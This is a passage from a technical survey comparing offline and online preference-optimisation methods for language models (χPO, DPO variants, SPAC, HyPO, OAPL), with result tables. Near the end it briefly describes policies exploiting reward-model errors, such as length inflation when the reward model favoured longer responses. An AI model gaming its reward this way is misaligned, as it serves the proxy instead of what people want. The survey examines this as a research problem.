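| 0.05 | 0.995 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.47 |

Always writing the safe response would earn an average reward of 0.5, while the reference policy earns about 0.26. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty lowers the probability of the safe response from 0.50 to 0.40, even though raters prefer it to the worthless response about 62% of the time. The chi-squared penalty raises that probability to 0.93.

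The chi-squared policy does worse when the reward model happens to be right. At $\beta=0.05$, the KL-penalised policy would write the best response almost every time and earn nearly 1, while the chi-squared policy would write it only 5% of the time. The limit on the ratio also applies to rare responses that have strong support in the log. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the probability of a response that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 attempts can't rise much above 0.2%, however many raters have praised it. A smaller $\beta$ relaxes the limit but also weakens the protection.

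The penalty also depends on how rare a response is under the reference policy, not on whether it is missing from the log. In the earlier example, where B is missing from the log and a value model scores it at 4, the chi-squared policy at $\beta=1$ still gives B a probability of 0.60 because the reference policy already gave it 0.3. This is better than the 0.85 under the KL penalty, but it is still a bad policy.

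Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training one-billion-parameter Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a fixed baseline, and each score is the average of three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
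| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual settings ($\beta=0.05$ and one pass), the difference is within the margin of error. Poorly chosen settings do far less damage with χPO, though it also declined after four passes at $\beta=0.05$. Nguyen and colleagues' results with a chi-squared penalty are consistent with this.

### A likelihood term from a game

Many developers add ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses to the DPO loss to keep their probabilities from falling. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this term from a game between the policy and a reward function:

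$$\max_\pi\min_r\left\{\eta\left(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r(x,y')]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)+L_D(r)\right\}$$

Here $L_D(r)$ is the usual loss for fitting a reward model to the labels, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a baseline policy that the log covers. The inner minimum selects a reward function that fits the labels fairly well but is as unfavourable as possible to the policy's own responses. The labels tightly constrain the reward where the log has plenty of them, but where it has none, the reward can fall to the lowest value the class of reward functions allows.

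The game turns into a simple loss in three steps:

1. If the class of reward functions is convex, meaning that it contains every average of two of its members, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter.
2. With the minimum on the outside, the best policy for each reward function is the familiar one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$, and its regularised score is the soft value.
3. Writing the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus the soft value cancels the soft value. What remains of the game is $-\beta\log\pi(y'|x)$ for the baseline's responses.

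The loss is therefore

$$L_{\text{DPO}}+\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\left[-\log\pi(y'|x)\right]$$

and Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the log as $y'$. They point out that changing $\beta$ in DPO only rescales each pair's gradient, whereas the new term also changes its direction.

In the example where raters compared only A and B, the DPO loss was the same whether the policy produced the unlogged response C never or 90% of the time. The likelihood term favors never producing C because, for any given ratio of A to B, the likelihood of A is highest when C has zero probability. A smaller $\eta$ only makes training approach that point more slowly. At that point, the policy's reward is 0.82 regardless of C's reward. This protects well against a harmful C, but if C's reward is 2, the policy still gets 0.82, while the true optimum gets 1.38.

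Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one based on Mistral and one on Gemma, with $\eta=0.005$ and all other settings the same as for DPO.

| Measure | Mistral: start | Mistral: DPO | Mistral: with likelihood term | Gemma: start | Gemma: DPO | Gemma: with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (1–10) | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length | 7.2% | 21.2% | 23.3% | 8.4% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

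With GPT-4 as the judge, the new method had win rates of 56% and 54% against DPO on held-out prompts. With 150 prompts per model, the margin of error is about eight points, so these results are compatible with no difference. Liu and colleagues also report that preferred responses kept a higher log-probability than under DPO, and take this as evidence of less over-optimisation. But the new term directly trains the model to keep that log-probability high. Razin and colleagues also found that filtering out pairs with similar responses protected refusals better than adding a likelihood term did.

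### Self-play with an adversarial critic

Ji and colleagues turn the same kind of game into a procedure with several rounds, called SPAC. The *critic* is a reward function that fits the labels while giving the current policy's responses a low average score relative to the logged ones. It only has to underestimate the policy's average reward, not the reward of every response, which makes it much easier to compute. In each round:

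1. The current policy $\pi_t$ writes one response $y$ to each prompt in the log.
2. Training finds the critic $f_t$ for these responses.
3. The next policy multiplies each probability by $e^{f_t/\eta}$ and renormalises. Here a larger $\eta$ means a smaller step.

Since $f_t$ equals $\eta\log(\pi_{t+1}/\pi_t)$ plus a constant for each prompt, the last two steps reduce to one update of the policy, with no separate critic network:

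$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\left[\eta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_t(y|x)}-\eta\log\frac{\pi(y'|x)}{\pi_t(y'|x)}\right]+\lambda\,L_{\text{DPO}}$$

The DPO loss uses $\pi_t$ as its reference policy and $\eta$ as its coefficient, and $y'$ is a logged response. The first term lowers the probability of the policy's own new responses relative to logged ones, unless the labels have the opposite effect. The method becomes SPIN, which trains the policy to imitate logged responses and avoid its own, when $\lambda=0$, and DPO when it runs for a single round with a very large $\lambda$.

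The policy generates text between rounds, so this method is not strictly offline. But nobody has to score that text, so the method works on logs of clicks or human comparisons. It requires generating one response per prompt. It also lowers the probability of new responses that may be better than anything in the log.

Ji and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee, assuming that the true reward is bounded and belongs to the class of rewards that the policies can express. The proof needs a $\lambda$ that grows with the square root of the number of pairs, but this made training numerically unstable. In their experiment, they instead set $\lambda=1$ and wrapped the first term in a log-sigmoid to stop it from falling without limit.

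They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for three rounds, using a different third of a 60,000-pair dataset in each. DPO training used two passes over the whole dataset. The table shows the average score on six knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and also the score on one of them, GSM8K, which tests grade-school mathematics.

| Training | Average | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.1 | 39.7 |
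| DPO | 62.0 | 36.0 |
| SPIN, best round | 62.7 | 39.0 |
| SPAC, round 1 | 63.1 | 38.7 |
| SPAC, round 2 | 64.4 | 41.6 |
| SPAC, round 3 | 64.5 | 40.9 |

SPIN got worse after its first round, while SPAC kept improving. Ji and colleagues suggest that pessimism limits overfitting and forgetting, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism, because SPAC also used newly generated text and an updated reference policy in every round, which DPO did not. All the results come from a single random seed.

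### What lowering the baseline does

Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ in asymmetric REINFORCE is the same as adding fine-tuning on the whole log with weight $\delta$. When the reward includes a KL term, the rest of the update minimises the variance loss, and Cao and colleagues show that the added fine-tuning then implements the same kind of pessimism as Liu and colleagues' game. In both, the fine-tuning corresponds to a reward function that fits the logged rewards but is unfavourable to the policy.

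For a policy with a separate logit for each response, setting the update to zero shows what training aims for:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\delta\,\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}+\text{constant}$$

where $\mu$ is the behaviour policy. The added term is linear in a probability ratio, like the new part of Huang and colleagues' link function, so lowering the baseline amounts to adding a chi-squared penalty of strength $\delta$. This penalty measures distance from the log itself, and training needs no behaviour-policy probabilities to apply it. A response that never appears in the log gets a probability of zero for any positive $\delta$.

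If the reference policy generated the logged responses and $\delta=\beta$, the optimal policy is the same as for χPO. In the three-response example at $\beta=1$, it assigns probabilities of 0.51 to A, 0.17 to B and 0.32 to C. Its expected reward is 1.14, compared with 1.38 under the KL penalty alone. All three rewards are known exactly here, so the loss of 0.24 comes entirely from the added caution.

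Cao and colleagues prove that the shortfall in the regularised score shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ prompts, with a factor that depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy alone. The theorem sets $\delta=(m-1)/(2m\sqrt n)$ for $m$ responses per prompt, so the method becomes less cautious as the number of prompts grows. With eight responses per prompt, $\delta$ is 0.039 for 128 prompts and 0.004 for 10,000. The proof requires the KL term, which Arnal and colleagues did not include in their experiments, so it doesn't directly explain their results.

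In the small test with six left-or-right choices, Cao and colleagues varied $\delta$ on logs in which 3% of choices were wrong. The best possible score is about 4.35.

| $\delta$ | Shortfall | Choices per attempt that the log never shows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.366 | 0.853 |
| 0.004 | 0.0027 | 0.0033 |
| 0.039 (from the theorem) | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| 0.309 | 0.0041 | 0.00003 |
| 3.87 | 0.0425 | 0.000003 |

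Even a tenth of the recommended shift removed nearly all of the shortfall. Too large a shift brought some of the shortfall back, because the policy increasingly copied the log. The test favours pessimism, since the behaviour policy already chose correctly 97% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the optimal policy.

### Conditions that developers cannot check

All of these guarantees assume that the log covers some good policy, but nobody can compute $C^\pi$ for a good policy before finding one. The best $\beta$ for χPO also depends on that coefficient, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose $\beta$ from data. They offer a setting that depends on the amount of data instead, but the bound then grows with $C^\pi$ rather than its square root. Their bound also contains the factor $e^{2R}$, which is about 3,000 when rewards range from 0 to 4. They consider such a factor unavoidable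 under the Bradley-Terry model.

Huang and colleagues object that the convexity assumption behind the likelihood term does not hold for language models, and prove that the single-policy guarantee fails without it. Their four-response example shows why. Suppose the policy class contains only two policies, one for each guess about which rare response is good. By symmetry, both give every logged response the same probability, so the likelihood term is the same for both. A convex class would also contain the policy that rates both rare responses at 0.5. At $\beta=0.1$, that policy produces the safe response 97% of the time, compared with 40% for the other two, so the likelihood term would be higher for it.

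Liu and colleagues note that the assumption holds for some classes, such as rewards that are linear in known features. Cao and colleagues similarly require that, for any two policies in the class, the class also contain one whose whole-response probabilities are proportional to a weighted geometric mean of theirs. They concede that this may fail for models that generate text token by token. A class built from a convex set of reward functions would satisfy the condition, but computing a single policy's probabilities would then require summing over all possible continuations. They leave removing the condition as an open problem.

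χPO avoids convexity but assumes that the rewards implied by the policy, $\beta\phi(z)$, never differ too much between any two responses. Huang and colleagues reply to the obvious worry that developers can measure this range and control it by clipping. However, the clip in the loss acts only on logged pairs. If raters compared only A and B, the χPO loss, like DPO's, does not determine the probability of C. At $\beta=1$, limiting the implied rewards to a range of 4 would cap C at 0.51, compared with 0.87 for DPO, but nothing in the loss enforces that limit on C.

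The guarantees for preference pairs also assume the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is not enough for general preferences, which may be circular. They construct two problems that differ only in preferences that can't be learned from the log, and show that every algorithm falls at least 1/8 short of the best solution on one of them, however large the log is.

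## What fixed data costs compared with fresh samples

Coverage guarantees describe the worst that offline training can do. To learn what a fixed log costs in practice, researchers train the same model with and without fresh samples. Their results vary widely, partly because "fixed data" can mean any of three things:

- People or other models wrote the responses, and nobody knows with what probabilities.
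- The starting model wrote them just before training, so it's also the reference policy.
- The model in training wrote them some updates ago and will soon write more.

The benefit of fresh samples also depends on the source of the reward. A program that checks answers provides new information about every fresh sample. A reward model trained only on the logged comparisons adds no information beyond the log, so it isn't obvious that fresh samples scored by it should help.

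### Online and offline training on the same comparisons

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, studied this second case with T5 models, which are now old. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters to relabel four public datasets of comparisons. They trained the offline policy on these pairs with the IPO loss. For the online policy, they trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs, used it to label fresh responses, and trained on those with the same loss. They had first fine-tuned the starting model on all the logged responses, so these resemble responses the model would write itself.

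Online training reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets. It also generally did better at equal KL divergence from the starting model, so its advantage didn't come only from moving farther from that model. The difference was large for summarisation and helpfulness, and smaller for harmlessness and Chat arena, a set of chatbot comparisons. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and run lengths for offline training, but for online training they used a single configuration that earlier work had tuned on the summarisation task.

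They then tested five explanations:

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The log covers too few responses | Save every pair from an online run, shuffle the pairs and train offline on them | Little improvement, except on Chat arena |
| The logged responses are poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| The offline policy judges pairs badly | Compare its accuracy on pairs with its win rate | Little correlation |
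| The loss contrasts two responses | Fine-tune on the better response of each pair | The gap remained, except on Chat arena |
| The model is too small | Increase it from 770 million to 11 billion parameters | The gap shrank slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. A little shuffling did no harm, but thorough shuffling removed most of the advantage, so the pairs seem to help most when they resemble the policy's current outputs. The shuffled pairs came closer to online results for larger models and for fine-tuning on the better response, so coverage explained more of the gap in those cases. However, collecting the saved pairs requires running online training first.

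The theory behind these losses predicts that the trained policy will be at least somewhat better than the one that wrote the data, but in the second test it was far worse. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the behaviour policy can write every response. A loss on pairs also constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of two logged responses, and if the starting model would almost never write either one, that ratio hardly affects its output. Pairs with one response from the starting model and one from an early online policy worked better than pairs from an early and a late online policy. With these losses, training on excellent responses from a different model can therefore work less well than training on mediocre responses from the model itself.

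A policy's accuracy at ranking pairs was a poor guide to the quality of its writing, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also found. Offline policies ranked 60–70% of the logged pairs correctly and online policies fewer than half, yet the online policies wrote better responses. All the evaluations used training prompts, so they don't show how the methods compare on new ones.

### What a separate preference model adds

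Online training on preferences usually adds a separate preference model as well as fresh text. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons overlooked how much that model contributes. It compares offline DPO with iterative DPO. In each round of iterative DPO, the current policy writes several responses per prompt, a preference model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.

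Their experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless prompts and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model was used to label the data and score the results. The preference model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and was trained only on the logged data. Three rounds of iterative DPO still beat offline DPO at both sizes. The separate preference model was also more accurate on newly generated responses than the DPO policy's log-ratios were when used as rewards.

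Zhang and colleagues' remedy, DP3O, is fully offline. It trains a preference model on the logged data, then trains the policy with DPO on a mixture of the original labels and the preference model's probabilities. They report that it performs about as well as iterative DPO with about 42% less training time.

Part of the gain may come from the finite target that probabilities give DPO, rather than from better knowledge of preferences. Label smoothing also gives DPO a finite target, without a preference model. If a preference model favours A over B with probability 0.73, averaging that probability equally with a label that always favours A gives a target margin of $1.86/\beta$.

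These results may be consistent with those of Tang and colleagues. A policy that classifies pairs well may still generate poor text, but more accurate labels can help any policy trained on them.

### Fresh text without fresh labels

Another part of the gap may come from the KL penalty. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that online training measures the penalty on the policy's current responses, whereas DPO enforces it only on logged ones. They prove that DPO and IPO need a log that covers the responses of every possible policy, while online training needs coverage only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

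The limit on the divergence follows from the objective. The best online policy scores at least as high on the objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero. So $\beta$ times the best policy's divergence can't exceed its gain in estimated reward over the reference policy. If the reward model's estimates lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, that gain is at most $2R'$, and the divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$.

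This limit can be loose. With estimates between −2 and 2 and $\beta=1$, it is 4 nats. In the three-response example, a policy that always writes C has a divergence of only 1.61 nats, so the limit allows a policy to always write a response that nobody compared. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a probability ratio can be very large even when the divergence is small, and they assume good coverage inside the limit. Their result does rule out a policy that writes text the reference policy could never produce.

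They turned the idea into a method, HyPO, which trains on logged pairs with the DPO loss and computes an additional KL penalty on fresh responses. Nobody has to label those responses, so the method also works when the only feedback is a log of human comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, with averages over three runs, it did better than DPO:

| Model | Method | GPT-4 win rate | KL from the reference |
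|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO therefore recovered some of the lost performance without new information about quality. Its win rates were still lower than those of PPO in an earlier study with a similar set-up. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with only the last four layers trained, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 26.0 to 28.4 with DPO and to 30.7 with HyPO. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

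*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also uses logged and fresh data for different purposes. Its method, ComPO, takes the direction of each update from logged pairs in which the policy gives both responses similar likelihoods. The online version uses unlabelled responses from the current policy only to adjust the step size.

### How often the data need refreshing

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses written by a copy of the model, and varied how often they refreshed that copy. In the offline runs they never refreshed it, so the starting model wrote all the responses. In the other runs they replaced it with the current policy every 100, 10 or 5 updates, or after every update. A program checked the mathematics answers. For chat, an existing reward model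 ranked the responses, and GPT-4 judged the trained models.

| Training | MATH-500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| DPO, never refreshed | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | too unstable | too unstable |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7 | 58.5 |
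| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's gain on the first three benchmarks and a quarter of it on Arena-Hard. Occasionally refreshing the samples recovered nearly all of the remaining gain. On mathematics, refreshing them every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them after every update.

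Chat seems to need fresher data, but the two tasks also differed in how often training reused a response. The mathematics set had about 260,000 problems, while the chat set had 1,000 prompts, which the model went through in 32 updates. Refreshing the chat data every 100 updates therefore means about three passes over the same responses. Without any refresh, the full run of 1,500 updates makes about 47 passes, although the researchers scored the best checkpoint, which may have come earlier. Some of the drop in chat performance with offline training may therefore come from repetition.

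The chat results also show that a separate preference model can't fully explain the gap between offline and online DPO. The gap was still large when the same reward model ranked the responses for both. Here the online run did get new information, because the reward model was external and scored each new response.

Even with refreshing, DPO training sometimes diverged suddenly. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced these failures by increasing epsilon in the Adam optimiser, a constant that limits how much Adam magnifies very small gradients. The larger epsilon slowed learning, but they could offset this with a higher learning rate.

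### Why a few rounds can be enough

Each refresh of the data improves its coverage of the responses that matter in the next round of training. Suppose one response has a reward of 2, every other response has a reward of 0, and the reference policy produces the good one 1% of the time. A log of eight samples then has an 8% chance of containing it. If training reaches the optimum for $\beta=1$, the good response's probability rises to 7%, and eight new samples have a 44% chance of containing it. After a second round, its probability is 36%, and eight new samples have a 97% chance of containing it.

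*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses this effect for DPO in rounds, assuming a simple softmax policy and Bradley-Terry preferences. It proves that if all the pairs come from the starting policy, the number needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ times a coverage coefficient. In the worst case, sampling only from the starting policy requires exponentially more pairs than sampling from each new policy.

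In the first round of the calculation above, 92% of logs don't contain the good response, so training can raise its probability only by generalising from other prompts. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes the same point about online preference methods, which can't easily discover good behaviour that the policy rarely produces. Logs from a stronger model or a person could supply such examples, though training on them by imitation would probably work better than using a loss on pairs.

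### Training for hundreds of updates on the model's own samples

In recent experiments on mathematics and code, training tolerated much longer delays between generating responses and learning from them than the usual handful of updates. Tian, Xie and Wei, in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, generate responses only four times in 4,096 updates, whereas standard GRPO would do so 1,024 times. Each stage generates a large log of responses from the current model, then trains on it for 1,024 updates. The first stage is therefore offline training on the starting model's responses, with their probabilities recorded, in a single pass through the log.

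With the wide clip of 0 to 5, the model learned well on this old data before training collapsed, as the section on importance weights describes. To find the cause, Tian and colleagues looked for tokens in below-average responses whose probability had fallen to less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. Removing those tokens from the update didn't prevent collapse, but removing the tokens that followed them did. The current policy would almost never reach those later tokens, yet GRPO keeps penalising them at nearly full strength because each token's weight doesn't account for the prefix.

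μ-GRPO discards an entire below-average response if it contains such a token. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and cut training time by a factor of 1.5 on average.

Other methods, including those that lost accuracy with reuse in the experiments by Li and colleagues, tolerate much less delay. The acceptance test in those experiments still accepted 80–95% of tokens at 16 updates per batch, so training can suffer even when most tokens look fresh. None of those algorithms discarded whole responses as μ-GRPO does, which may explain some of the difference in tolerance.

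Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, use regression instead of importance weights. Their method, OAPL, adapts A*-PO to old samples. For $G$ responses from the generating policy $\pi_{\text{gen}}$, it minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}\left(\beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_i|x)}-r(x,y_i)+\hat V(x)\right)^2,\qquad \hat V(x)=\beta_1\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta_1}$$

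The reference policy in this loss is whichever version of the model generated the responses. At each refresh, OAPL updates that version and deletes all the old responses, so every value estimate comes from a single policy.

Like A*-PO, OAPL uses a much smaller $\beta_2$ than $\beta_1$, in this case 0.001 and 1. If one response in eight is right and gets a reward of 1, the penalty on a wrong response stops only after its log-probability has fallen by 195. That gives a short answer almost no protection, which could be dangerous with old data. But over a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens, it is a drop of about 2% in the average token's probability, so even this tiny $\beta_2$ can limit how far the policy moves. This may be why OAPL stays stable, although Ritter and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

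The mathematics experiment used OAPL to train Qwen3-4B-Thinking, refreshing the generating model every 50 updates. The GRPO baseline used samples at most one update old, with importance weights. OAPL had higher accuracy on all three sets of competition problems with one, five or ten attempts per problem. Only GRPO's outputs lost variety. OAPL training was also stable with a refresh every 100 updates.

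This doesn't show that old samples are as good as fresh ones, because the two methods use different losses. A run of OAPL with a refresh after every update would have measured the effect of the delay alone. The scores are also averages of each run's best result on the test problems. The researchers tuned OAPL's two coefficients by trying four combinations, but they describe no similar search for GRPO.

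Their code experiment comes closer to offline training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers dropped the problems on which all eight failed. They trained on the rest for one pass of about 400 updates, then generated a second log of solutions for 4,000 problems and made four passes over it. The resulting model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder, which other developers had trained from the same starting model with a modified GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 generated solutions, while DeepCoder used about 650,000, or 580,000 if its shorter early solutions count as half.

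Ritter and colleagues couldn't reproduce DeepCoder's published 60.6% on LiveCodeBench, and it scored lower in their test. They also chose the OAPL checkpoint that did best on that benchmark out of four. The saving in samples is large enough to hold despite these caveats, but the claim of slightly better accuracy may not hold.

### Logs that people wrote

These successes with old samples all used logs from known sources. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained on a log by unknown authors, the human-written Python programs in CodeNet. They grouped the programs in fours, as in the study of collapse, and made no correction for who wrote them. The table shows the percentage of problems Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved in one attempt. The offline reinforcement learning run standardised rewards within each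 group, as GRPO does.

| Training | APPS+, introductory | APPS+, interview | APPS+, competition | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 64.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.2 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 63.2 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 7.7 | 12.1 | 2.7 | 64.0 |

Neither method helped on MBPP, where the model was already strong. Supervised fine-tuning did better on introductory problems, but on competition problems, reinforcement learning raised the share solved with ten attempts from 8.2% to 11.5%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 6.3%. The absolute gains are small, and Wu and colleagues give no margins of error.

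The 0.5-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing on APPS+ from signed advantages, which can be positive or negative. It solved 0.6% of interview problems that way, compared with 1.9% after fine-tuning and 2.2% with exponential advantage weights, which are always positive. On MBPP, signed advantages did best, at 39.4%, compared with 35% for either alternative and 36.2% before training. In the study of collapse, the same model started at 0% on MBPP. A different prompt or answer format probably explains the different starting scores, which strengthens the suspicion that much of the gain in that study came from the model learning to answer in code.

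Wu and colleagues limited each run to one graphics card and had no online baseline, so they can't measure what fresh samples would have added. An online baseline would need careful tuning, as the poor PPO run in the A-LoL experiments shows. Their gains are smaller than the OAPL code experiment might lead one to hope, but the models, budgets and losses all differ, so nobody can yet attribute the difference to the source of the logged data.

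### Reward models become less reliable, answer checkers do not

Offline DPO fell behind with both kinds of reward, but the risks of using fresh samples differ between them. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, the preference model became less accurate during online training as the policy's responses became less like the logged ones. Labelling new responses with the same model therefore helps less in later rounds, and developers may have to collect new human comparisons to update it. A program that compares an answer with the correct one stays equally accurate however the policy changes.

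This makes it risky to apply the results on mathematics and code to preference tasks. OAPL penalizes the policy for moving away from its latest copy but not from the original model, so over repeated refreshes the policy can move any distance from the original. This is suitable when the reward stays correct, but with a learned reward, moving that far would let the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes.

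Lanchantin and colleagues saw a mild form of this in chat. Responses grew longer during online training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores, so the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score. In mathematics training, the policy's token choices instead became much less varied, and in some runs its answers suddenly became very short, especially when the reference policy stayed fixed.

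Skills learned from one reward didn't carry over well to the other. Online training on chat alone cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training with both chat and mathematics prompts in each batch brought accuracy to 57.3%, close to the 58.7% from training on mathematics alone, and produced slightly higher chat scores than training on chat alone.
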